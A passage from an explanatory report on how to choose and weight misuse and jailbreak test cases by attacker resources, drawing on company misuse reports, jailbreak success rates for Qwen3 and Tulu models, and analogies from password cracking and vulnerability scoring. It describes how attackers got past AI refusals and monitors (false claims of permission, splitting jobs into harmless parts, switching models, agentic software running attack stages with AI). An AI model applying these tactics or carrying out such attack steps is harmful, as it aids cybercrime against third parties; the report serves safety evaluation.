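The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines averaged 56.4 points out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. However, a list of techniques can omit what makes an attacker dangerous. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out for building software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this, so a test set with one case per technique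 would omit it, even if the cases were weighted perfectly by frequency.

#### The rise in risk within a year

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Taken at face value, these figures mean that weights based on the first six months were badly out of date by the end of the year.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from about 0.50 to 1.28. For detection to explain the whole increase, Anthropic would have needed to become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a big improvement for six months, but it is possible, particularly if investigators were looking for the most serious cases.

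As a second sign of change, the researchers report that requests for help with finding accounts on a target system rose by 8.9% and those for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. This fits a move towards live operations, but it isn't independent evidence, because a change in which accounts Anthropic caught would also change the mix of techniques. Improvements in Claude could also have raised the scores, since the model's contribution is one of the three components. Some real increase in risk seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

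### Skill and what it predicts

Anthropic's results and the prompt logs seem to conflict on how much an attacker's skill matters. Cisco Talos concluded that skill largely determines how effectively a person can use AI and how much impact they have. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between account holders' technical sophistication and their risk scores, after removing sophistication from the scores so that it wouldn't be correlated with itself. Differences in sophistication therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

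Much of the conflict may come from measuring different things. The prompt logs show what attackers achieved, while Anthropic's score is closer to a measure of the help they received and the harm it could do. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, a novice can do one step alone and four with AI, while an expert can do six alone and nine with AI. Both gain three steps, but only the expert gets close to finishing, so skill predicts the result but not the amount of help.

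This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Anthropic's score includes impact, although it counts potential as well as observed impact. Cisco Talos describes AI as a force multiplier for sophisticated attackers, which suggests that experts, who already start ahead, also gain more steps than novices do.

Both studies also have features that could exaggerate the difference between them. In the prompt-log study, researchers judged people's skill from the same files that showed their results, so they may have rated people as skilled because they built something impressive. This would make skill look more important than it is. Anthropic's selection may have had the opposite effect. If investigators notice an account either because its owner seems skilled or because the requests look dangerous, the sample leaves out unskilled people with harmless-looking requests. The unskilled people who remain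 are those with dangerous requests, which makes skill look less important than it is among attackers generally. Errors in rating people's skill would also weaken the correlation.

"Skill" may be too broad a category. The bulk mailer understood email providers' limits and sender reputations very well but depended on AI for nearly all the programming. The French-speaking attacker was also better at running an intrusion than at writing software. For both, AI made up for weak programming, but they already knew their trade. The operator of the hijacked TVs lacked both kinds of knowledge and struggled to get beyond a basic tool. A few cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to list programming and knowledge of the crime separately in an attacker's profile.

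The weak correlation Anthropic reported is a reason to include ambitious requests from unskilled users in a test set, but it doesn't show that those users could do as much damage with the answers as skilled users could.

### Reports from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Three other companies publish regular accounts of misuse, mostly as case studies without a total count of cases. Google's are the most useful for following changes over time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which the group updates every few months, described attackers in late 2025 as mainly becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware. By May 2026, the group was describing industrial-scale use.

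The September edition describes a criminal group that used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for AI agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that AI lets such groups work at a scale more typical of state-backed ones. State-backed groups often used AI for ordinary tasks, and one linked to Iran used it to find email addresses and translate text.

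In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the attackers' system monitored widely used software for security fixes, worked out what flaw each fix repaired, and attacked systems that still had the flaw. The stolen data appears to have come from French websites in media, entertainment and education.

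Only 6.5% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used AI to move between machines, and the study period ended eight months before this report. We can't tell from one automated operation how common such attacks have become. But a tester who based a test set's weights on Anthropic's study in December 2026 would probably underweight attacks that run without supervision.

The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. In the earlier invented example of account bans, doubling the price of an account would raise the effective cost of a call from 52 cents to $1.02. But when an attacker uses a stolen account, the victim pays for the model's answers. In one intrusion, the attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the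 victim's cloud account. An attacker with very little money can therefore have a lot of computing power, and a profile that derives computing power from the budget would underestimate it.

OpenAI's reports concern scams and political influence more than hacking. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case studies, of which three are about scams and four about covert influence operations. This mix is very different from Anthropic's, but the difference doesn't show that the two companies have different kinds of criminal users, because Anthropic set out to study cyberattacks and OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

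Many of the requests in these operations would not appear on any list of harmful prompts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America run through a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. A request to tidy up a progress report needs no jailbreak, and a monitor could catch these users only by looking at who they were and what they did across many conversations. This kind of misuse therefore belongs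 in a test of monitors more than in a test of refusals.

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) agrees with Google that AI is lowering the cost of sophisticated attacks and that attackers steal AI capacity. It also reports that attackers still often break in by deceiving people through phishing and impersonation. This supports giving substantial weight to requests for persuasive messages in a test set, although the report's general findings don't show how many such messages came from AI.

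### Attackers missing from the records

All of this evidence comes from attackers whom somebody noticed. If f(a) is the share of attackers who use method a, and d(a) is the chance that such an attacker ends up in the records, then

observed share of a ∝ f(a)·d(a).

Records of banned accounts overrepresent methods that a company can detect, while Sangfor's test sets have the opposite bias.

The bias can be large. Suppose there are 900 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and a company catches 20% of the careless and 2% of the careful. Its records will contain 180 careless attackers and two careful ones, so careful attackers will make up about 1% of the records, although they are 10% of the population.

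The prompt logs have a similar bias. Attackers who leave their logs exposed online may be less likely to use sophisticated methods than those who delete their files, so the absence of encoding in these logs is weaker evidence than it first appears. It also depends on the models in use at the time. Attackers don't need more complicated methods when a false claim of permission works, but they could quickly start using them if developers began checking such claims.

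Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages and combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The Spanish-speaking thief disappeared from one model's records by switching to another. The system in Google's November report partly used models running on the attackers' own machines, where no AI company could monitor them. If refusals drive the most determined people away, a company with strong safeguards will see fewer of these people in its data and may conclude that they are rare.

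Companies also have some reason to care how the results look. A company may want to show that it catches serious criminals, and security companies sell protection against them. I see no sign that any of these companies invented cases, but they choose which ones to publish, and outsiders can't check the rest. Fraud researchers face similar problems when they rely on cases that investigators have already labelled.

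The most serious gap is biological misuse. The prompt-log study and Anthropic's 832 accounts cover cybercrime, and the OpenAI cases described here cover scams and propaganda. None provides a count of people seeking biological weapons. A tester can't fill this gap by assuming they would behave like hackers, who can run malware to see whether it works. Someone who asks about a pathogen may have no safe or quick way to check the answer.

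### Using observed misuse to set weights

Records of misuse are most reliable as proof that attackers use a method. Real attackers are known to have falsely claimed permission, run long sessions with coding agents, divided jobs into harmless-looking parts, and moved to another model after a refusal, which justifies including these cases in a cyber test set. The absence of a method from the records doesn't justify excluding it, because the method may be rare or just well hidden.

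The records are much less reliable for setting exact weights, but they can provide a starting point. A tester can take an observed share and calculate what the true share would be if some attackers were more likely to be caught than others. For example, 6.5% of the accounts in Anthropic's records used AI to move between machines. If such attackers were five times as likely as others to be caught, their true share would be about 1.4%. If they were a fifth as likely, it would be about 26%. The factor of five is an assumption, and someone who knows how the company detects misuse could replace it with a better estimate.

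For example, suppose attacks by these people succeed 80% of the time and attacks by everyone else succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate would be 11% with the low weight and 28% with the high one. A company could reasonably publish that range, together with the dates of the data behind it. If one model does better than another across the whole range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between them.

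Observed misuse helps estimate the weights w(a) in the formula for an overall success rate, but the success rates s(a) have to come from controlled tests. Guru and colleagues don't report how often Claude refused, and the prompt-log study gives examples rather than rates.

For biological misuse, there is no observed share of attacks for each method to adjust. This matters less because the relevant measure for such a severe harm is the highest success rate of any method, which doesn't depend on how common each method is. Measuring it does require a list of the methods attackers could use within the stated limits, including ones nobody has yet been caught using.

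## How to choose and weight test cases by attacker resources

An evaluator who has described the attackers, priced their attacks and studied the records of misuse can build a test set in four steps.

1. List the types of attacker and estimate what share of attack attempts each type makes.
2. For each type, list the attacks that fit its limits on money, time, skill, access, data and computing power, and estimate how often it would use each one.
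3. Draw test cases separately for each type and run them within that type's budget.
4. Combine the results using the estimated shares and, if the decision calls for it, the severity of the harm.

Let f(g) be the share of attempts made by attackers of type g, u(a, g) the share of those attempts that use attack a, and s(a, g) the success rate. The average success rate is then

R = Σ f(g)·R(g), where R(g) = Σ u(a, g)·s(a, g).

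An attack's success rate depends partly on the attacker, because experts succeed more often than novices with most methods. The same attack can appear on several lists, since a state team can do anything a novice can.

The lists should include simple attacks, such as the repeated plain requests that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on a small Llama 2 model, with 50 tries per request and a setting that makes replies more random. They got at least one success on 83% of requests, although some of those weren't really harmful. Most of the specialised jailbreaks in the study they were checking had scored below 60% on that model.

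*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) applies the last step to types of harm instead of types of attacker. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In a collection of real chats, hateful requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold one in use.

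### Sampling within each group

Drawing cases separately for each group is called stratified sampling. The number of cases a group gets doesn't have to match its share of real attacks, because the evaluator can weight each group's results by that share afterwards.

Suppose that novices make 90% of attempts and succeed 2% of the time, criminal groups make 9% and succeed 20% of the time, and state teams make 1% and succeed 60% of the time. Overall, 4.2% of attempts succeed. The table shows two ways to divide 1,200 independent cases among these groups, with the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

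| Group | True success rate | Cases in proportion to attempts | Margin | Equal numbers of cases | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 1,080 | ±0.8 | 400 | ±1.4 |
| Criminal groups | 20% | 108 | ±7.5 | 400 | ±3.9 |
| State teams | 60% | 12 | ±28 | 400 | ±4.8 |
| Weighted average | 4.2% | 1,200 | ±1.1 | 1,200 | ±1.3 |

Groups of equal size make the average slightly less precise but the result for state teams far more precise. They are worth using unless only the average matters.

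Timm and colleagues similarly spread their jailbreaks evenly over the core strategies, so their overall rates give every strategy the same weight, regardless of how often real attackers use it.

Each group needs enough cases to support the evaluator's claims about it. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if attacks succeed 1% of the time, a test needs 299 independent cases to have less than a 5% chance of recording no successes. If they succeed 0.1% of the time, it needs about 3,000.

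Independence is hard to achieve, because cases built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1, the set is worth only 29% of its nominal size.

Kaur also counts an adaptive attack as a single trial, however many messages the attacker sends, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. Running 299 trials of an expert attacker would therefore take 299 sessions, each started from scratch. Few evaluators could run that many, so results for the most skilled attackers will usually come from only a few sessions.

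### Correcting a set that already exists

Evaluators often have to work with cases that somebody else collected. They can correct the mix by giving each case an importance weight,

w = p(real) / p(test),

where p(real) is the share of real attacks that are of the case's type and p(test) is that type's share of the test set. The corrected success rate is the total weight of the successful cases divided by the total weight of all cases. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) describes the same ratio as a way to estimate how well a system recognises sounds when people have labelled only an unrepresentative part of the recordings.

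The correction works poorly when the weights are extreme. Imagine a set of 1,000 cases with 980 elaborate jailbreaks and 20 plain false claims of permission, and suppose that real attackers use the plain claims 90% of the time. Each plain case then gets a weight of 0.9/0.02 = 45, and each elaborate one a weight of about 0.1. A standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

n(eff) = (Σw)² / Σw².

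The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 40,510, or about 25. The evaluator has paid for 1,000 cases but gets roughly the precision of 25, and a single plain case can move the overall result by 4.5 percentage points. Adding 200 more plain cases, which are probably the cheapest to write, would raise the effective sample size to about 270. Collecting more of the underrepresented cases is usually better than relying on large weights.

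The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because it assumes that results vary about equally in every group. For the equal groups in the earlier table, the effective sample size is 489 out of 1,200, which would imply a margin of ±1.8 points. The actual margin is ±1.3, because the novices have most of the weight and nearly always fail.

A larger difficulty is that p(real) may be unknown for some types of case. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), a paper on predictions for places on a map, instead uses calibration weighting, which adjusts the weights until the set matches a few known totals. For example, about 80% of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used Claude Code. A tester could adjust the weights in a cyber test set until coding-agent sessions make up 80% of the total weight, without estimating every method's share. The result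 would still reflect any bias in which accounts Anthropic caught.

### A ranking that depends on the mix

The results that Ehghaghi and colleagues got for Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version can be used to work out exactly when the weights change a ranking. Gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests to the original model and 67% of requests to the safety-trained one. Repeated rewriting by a second model succeeded on 98% and 75%. If attackers use gradient search for a share g of their attempts and rewriting for the rest, the average success rates are:

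original: 0.36g + 0.98(1 − g) = 0.98 − 0.62g

safety-trained: 0.67g + 0.75(1 − g) = 0.75 − 0.08g

These are equal when 0.54g = 0.23, or g ≈ 43%. The safety-trained model is safer only if gradient search makes up less than 43%.

The threshold is much lower, about 9%, if attackers use ready-made templates instead of rewriting. Templates succeeded on 86% of requests to the original and 83% to the safety-trained version, so safety training has only a three-point advantage against templates, compared with a 31-point disadvantage under gradient search.

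The safety-trained model is safer when gradient search makes up less than 9% of the attack mix and less safe when it makes up more than 43%. Both results hold however attackers divide the rest between rewriting and templates. Between the two thresholds, whether the model is safer depends on that split. Given the published margins of error, the upper threshold is between about 40% and 45%, but the lower one could be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

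An evaluator therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of how often attackers use gradient search. Against a chatbot whose weights are secret, attackers probably almost never use it, and none of the misuse cases described earlier involved it. An attacker can download an open-weight model like this one and run gradient search on the copy, but could also fine-tune the copy to stop refusing. The test didn't include fine-tuning.

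### Attacks missing from the set

Importance weights can't correct for an attack that is missing from the test set, because p(test) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Kaur makes the same point about clean results. A model might fail only on a kind of request that the test almost never includes but that makes up nearly all real use. It could pass the test perfectly and fail nearly every time in practice, so a clean result doesn't bound real-world harm unless something links the test cases to real use.

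If the evaluator can estimate how common the missing attacks are, some limit is possible. Let m be their share of real attempts and R the average success rate of the attacks that were tested. The true average then lies between

(1 − m)·R and (1 − m)·R + m.

With R at 4.2% and m at 10%, the range is 3.8% to 13.8%. The highest success rate has no such limit, because one missing attack could succeed every time.

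For example, Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, and no reweighting of their 1,500 fixed jailbreaks can show how often adaptive ones would succeed. An evaluator who leaves out an attack that attackers have the resources to run should list it as untested and use this range, instead of quietly spreading its share over the other attacks.

Checking how well a test set covers real attacks requires a sample of those attacks. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, whom the benchmarks were not meant to represent. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks it is more urgent to build one than to enlarge the existing benchmarks.

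### Rare attackers and severe harm

Weighting by frequency can hide the attackers who matter most. In the invented example, suppose a new filter cuts the state teams' success rate from 60% to 5%. The average falls from 4.2% to 3.65%. That drop is smaller than the margin of error under either sampling plan, so the developer could make or undo a very valuable improvement without being able to tell from the average.

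One remedy is to weight by severity as well. If v(g) is the harm done by a successful attack from group g, the expected harm per attempt is

H = Σ f(g)·R(g)·v(g).

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the severity of a harm by the likelihood that someone could carry it out with the model's answer. It assumes this likelihood falls as the required money, expertise and equipment increase. An attacker's resources therefore matter both for getting the answer and for using it. A jailbreak that gives a novice instructions for a nuclear weapon may have a lower expected harm than one that helps the same novice harass somebody.

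Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the cost of carrying out harmful requests on a five-point scale, and people checked some of the ratings. Requests in four benchmarks cost on average 1.47 times as much as harmful requests in two collections of real chats. This is some evidence that benchmarks give too much weight to expensive projects. However, many people who type a harmful request into a chatbot never intend to act on it, so the chats are better evidence of what people ask for than of who would cause harm.

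The results can also depend almost entirely on the severity scale. If successes by novices, criminal groups and state teams score 1, 3 and 5, state teams account for 29% of the expected harm in the example. That share rises to 99% if a state team's success does 1,000 times as much harm as a novice's. A five-point scale can't express the difference between an offensive message and a pandemic unless its points stand for very unequal amounts of harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for them.

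Money gives severity a clearer unit, but not necessarily a more certain value. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model fails on a copyright request | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that are relevant attacks | about 1% |
| Violation leads to legal action | about 0.2% |
| Queries per year | about 3.6 million |
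| Average damages | about $31,600 |

The product is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. Their high estimate for damages, $2.9 million, would make the product about 90 times larger. They also used the share of all jailbreak-like queries in place of the share that concern copyright, which probably makes the estimate too high. A developer could use a calculation like this to see which number is most worth improving, but it would be a mistake to treat the total as a forecast.

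The evaluator can instead use severity to decide how much evidence to demand. Kaur supposes that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely beforehand to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, the evaluator needs 915 trials without a failure before releasing it. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the evaluator needs 9,204. This approach still requires a judgement about severity, but that judgement doesn't change the success rates, so readers who disagree with it can still use them.

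### Separate results for each attacker

The simplest way to show how a system performs against rare attackers is to publish a separate result for each group of attackers. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes this option for attacks on image classifiers, along with two others: an average weighted by how often attackers use each attack, and the worst result for any attack. It tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but the averages didn't show that every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

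*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends, as a compromise for AI benchmarks in general, publishing a score weighted by actual use alongside a separate test of rare, serious failures. A misuse test could likewise give an average for novices and fraudsters and separate results for the few attackers who might cause mass deaths. This gives each group a suitable measure and avoids having to weigh phishing messages against biological weapons on a single scale.

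Separate results have to be combined by the reader, which is a drawback for a company choosing between two models that are each better against some attackers. Publishing them is still better than publishing only an average, because readers can calculate an average from separate results but not the reverse.

### The worst result within a budget

An attacker who knows which attack works best will use it every time, so the usual mix of attacks is of little use for estimating this attacker's success rate. The evaluator should instead report the highest success rate among the attacks the attacker can afford. This requires only the attacker's budget and the list of attacks, not estimates of how often each attack is used.

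If ten attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests, the best single attack has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every request. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore advises testers to take the worst result for each test example across all attacks, then average those results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives similar advice, adding that when two defences face the same threat model, this method avoids reporting that each is better against a different attack.

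The best single attacks succeed on 98% of requests to one Qwen3 model and 83% of requests to the other, safety-trained one. Much of that 15-point gap could disappear if an attacker tried all three attacks on each request. If the attacks succeeded independently, the combined rates would be 99.8% and 98.6%. Some requests are probably easier than others for every attack, which would make the combined rates lower. The attacker would also need up to 30 tries per request instead of ten, so the evaluator has to decide whether the budget allows that many.

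According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, templates need the least compute to succeed on half the requests for both models, at 21.2 trillion operations per request for the original and 24.5 trillion for the safety-trained version. Gradient search needs 189 trillion on the safety-trained model and never reaches half on the original. That difference decided the ranking when gradient search had a large fixed share of the attempts, but it doesn't affect an attacker who is free to pick the attack that needs the least compute. That attacker needs about 16% more compute to break the safety-trained model.

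The worst result is a lower bound on what an attacker with that budget could achieve, because the attacker may know a better attack than any on the tester's list.

### Ranges of weights, and rankings that don't need them

An evaluator who needs an average but is unsure of the weights can calculate it for every plausible set of weights. If any mix of the three attacks is allowed, the average ranges from 36% to 98% for the original Qwen3 model and from 67% to 83% for the safety-trained one. Ranges this wide are of little use, and readers could mistake their overlap for evidence that the ranking is always in doubt.

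The models are easier to compare under narrower assumptions, and when the report gives the difference between them instead of two separate ranges. If gradient search makes up at most 5% of attempts, the attack success rate is between 1 and 23 points lower for the safety-trained model, however the remaining attempts are split between the other two attacks. The safety-trained model therefore ranks higher under that assumption, though its advantage could be trivial or large.

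Weights can't change the ranking of two models if one does better against every attack. For example, the version of Tulu 3 trained only on example answers did better than the next version against all three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues tried, by 17 to 33 percentage points, so any weighted average puts it ahead.

Weights also make little difference when they are unrelated to the success rates. If each case has a weight w and the weights average 1, then

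weighted rate − unweighted rate = the covariance of w and s,

which is close to zero unless attacks succeed noticeably more or less often on the heavily weighted cases. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) provides an example from tests of a system that answers questions about building rules. Weighting questions about threats to life three times as heavily as general ones, and questions about compliance twice as heavily, changed the error rate by about 4%, when it could have changed it by about 17%. Mistakes were only slightly more common on the life-safety questions.

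Before estimating how often each type of attack occurs, evaluators can check whether the weights could change the ranking of two models. For each type that attackers have the resources to carry out, they subtract one model's success rate from the other's. If all the differences have the same sign, the weights can't affect the ranking. If one or two types have the opposite sign, as gradient search does for the Qwen3 models, it is worth estimating how often attackers really use those types.

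## Evidence from passwords, software vulnerabilities and malware

Computer security researchers can sometimes check whether a more realistic attacker changes a test's result, because they can hire skilled attackers or look up what real ones have done. These checks have overturned some conclusions and left others almost unchanged.

### Password tools and hired professionals

Websites usually store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. A thief who steals the hashes can guess a password, scramble the guess the same way and look for a match. Researchers often measure a password's strength by how many guesses a cracking program needs to find it. This measure overstates the strength if real attackers guess better than the program.

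*Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) compared four automated methods of guessing passwords with analysts from KoreLogic, a company that recovers passwords for large firms. Two of the methods were the popular cracking tools John the Ripper and Hashcat, and the other two were statistical models that learn from leaked passwords. The researchers used passwords people created for earlier studies, because KoreLogic's analysts would have recognised most passwords from any major leak. The table shows results for 3,000 passwords of at least eight characters that mixed lowercase letters, capitals, digits and symbols.

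| Attack | Share of passwords guessed |
|---|---|
| Hashcat, default settings | About 2% |
| John the Ripper, default settings | Under 3% |
| John the Ripper, tuned | 29% |
| Hashcat, tuned | 30% |
| Any of the four tuned methods, within 10 trillion guesses | Over 40% |
| Professionals, within 100 trillion guesses | 44% |

The default settings caused the largest error. Anyone relying on Hashcat's defaults would have judged about 98% of these passwords safe, but professionals could guess 44% of them. Several earlier studies had used default settings. Better settings were not hard to get. The rules for John the Ripper came from a public password-cracking contest, and an experienced Hashcat user shared his own.

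A single tuned tool still fell well short of the professionals. Ur and colleagues came much closer by counting a password as guessed if any of the four automated methods guessed it. Up to about 10 trillion guesses, the professionals never did much better than this combination and often did worse. Then a KoreLogic analyst wrote new rules based on the passwords cracked so far, and the number of successes jumped. Most of the automated methods had reached their limits by then, so the combination is a good substitute for professionals only when modeling attackers who make fewer guesses.

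KoreLogic also attacked a separate set of passwords under restrictions. Its private rules for altering words helped much more than its private word lists, and rewriting the rules during the attack helped further, which suggests that its advantage came more from accumulated skill than from data.

Researchers comparing password policies, such as a minimum of 16 characters against a mixture of character types, would have reached fairly similar conclusions with any of the four methods. The methods differed much more on individual passwords. For 51% of the passwords that John the Ripper or one of the statistical models guessed, the two guess counts differed by more than a factor of ten. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try, while the statistical model never guessed it.

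Counting guesses also leaves out differences in cost. In three days, Hashcat made about 10¹⁵ guesses on a graphics processor worth roughly $500, while the slower statistical model made about 10¹⁰ on a $10,000 server. Hashcat is the better choice when each guess is quick to check. If the website scrambles passwords with a deliberately slow method, every guess is slow to check, and the statistical models' better early guesses justify the extra computing. Attackers of chatbots face a similar choice when they use more of their own computing power to send fewer requests to the target, as ReNeLLM does.

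The warning about default settings probably applies to language models, because automated jailbreaks also have settings that a real attacker would adjust. The remedy applies too, and it resembles Goodfellow's advice to take the worst result for each test example across all attacks.

It is less clear that a handful of automated attacks can approximate an expert's results against language models than against passwords. A stolen password file never changes, nobody can ban the person guessing, and a match proves that the guess was right. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer shares the first two features, but a commercial chatbot has none. None of FAR.AI's random jailbreaks was universal for Claude Fable 5. That would be strong reassurance if fixed attacks came as close to an expert's results on language models as they did on passwords, but the password study can't establish this.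 AISI's expert had to develop a new attack for the later of the two models that AISI timed.

### Severity scores and the flaws attackers exploit

Companies can't fix every known software flaw at once, and many decide which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. But attackers may ignore a severe flaw, just as they may ignore a jailbreak that works well in a laboratory.

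*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested these scores with a case-control study, a method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. This kind of study starts from the outcome and looks back to compare how common a suspected risk factor, such as a high severity score, is among cases and controls. Here the cases are flaws that attackers exploited, and the controls are flaws with similar characteristics.

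An earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), compares three policies for choosing which software flaws to fix. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score reduced risk by a negligible amount. Also requiring published code that demonstrated an attack might help a little more. Fixing flaws for which exploits were on sale in black markets reduced risk about as much as wearing a seat belt does. This fits the idea that resources determine which attacks people use, since a buyer doesn't need the skill or time to write an exploit.

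The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) builds evidence about exploitation into the score. It estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The security company Empirical Security, which runs the model, compares ways of choosing flaws by three measures:

- effort, the share of all published flaws that a company would have to fix
- coverage, the share of exploited flaws that are among those fixed
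- efficiency, the share of the fixed flaws that attackers exploited

Picking flaws at random would give equal effort and coverage, so coverage divided by effort measures how much better than chance a rule is. The first and third rows below come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the second comes from newer data that the company uses to promote a commercial product.

| Rule for choosing flaws | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Coverage ÷ effort |
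|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% | 1.5 |
| CVSS 9 or higher | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| EPSS version 4, set for about the same coverage as CVSS 7 | 6% | About 75% | 47% | About 12 |

Severity is therefore only a weak guide to what attackers exploit. A company that fixes every flaw rated 7 or higher does only about one and a half times as well as one that chooses at random. With EPSS, it could protect itself against roughly the same number of exploited flaws with about an eighth of the work.

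The current version of EPSS, released in June 2026, should do even better. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

These are a company's results for its own model, and they depend on which attacks somebody recorded. When Empirical Security added malware activity to the data for version 4, a given EPSS score no longer corresponded to the same amount of work. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post on this trade-off, attributes the change mainly to the new data. A flaw that attackers exploit without anyone noticing still counts as unexploited. Records of AI misuse likewise leave out misuse that nobody noticed.

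*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) is much more critical of EPSS. It examines the earlier EPSS scores, sampled once a month, of 1,226 flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5 in any of those monthly scores before entering the catalogue, and 22.4% had no earlier score. Among the flaws with an earlier score, about 26% had reached 0.5.

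Even a perfectly calibrated predictor could give most exploited flaws a low score. If 10,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation and 300 others each have an 80% chance, attackers will exploit about 500 from the first group and 240 from the second. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws will therefore have had a score of 0.05. A company should set its threshold according to how many flaws it can fix, and shouldn't wait for a score of 0.5.

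The scores in that study also end in December 2024, so they come from the first three versions of EPSS. The early versions were much weaker. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the third version scored 0.779 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.429 for the second.

The same critics also compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Attackers were known to have exploited 13 of the 600. Of these 13, 12 had a CVSS score of at least 7, while nine had an EPSS score below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score. This is only weak evidence that CVSS is better, because its top three score bands contained more than half of all 600 flaws, and 13 cases are too few to settle the matter.

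The closest equivalent of CVSS for language models is a scheme that grades jailbreaks by the harm they could enable. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal is somewhat broader because it also includes how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. The software results are a good reason not to treat any such grade as an estimate of how often attackers will use a jailbreak.

Building an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would be much harder. Empirical Security collects evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws every month, and each flaw has a standard identifier. Jailbreaks are easy to reword, so it isn't obvious when two reports describe the same one, and most of the evidence is in AI companies' private logs. A simpler step, based on the black-market result, would be to give more weight to jailbreaks that attackers can buy or download as working tools. This wouldn't help with biological misuse, for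 which there is almost no record of past attacks.

### Malware detectors tested on the wrong mixture

A malware detector sorts apps into harmful and harmless ones. Researchers often summarise its accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall R is the share of malware that the detector flags. Published F1 scores for detectors of Android malware had reached 0.99, which suggested that the problem was almost solved.

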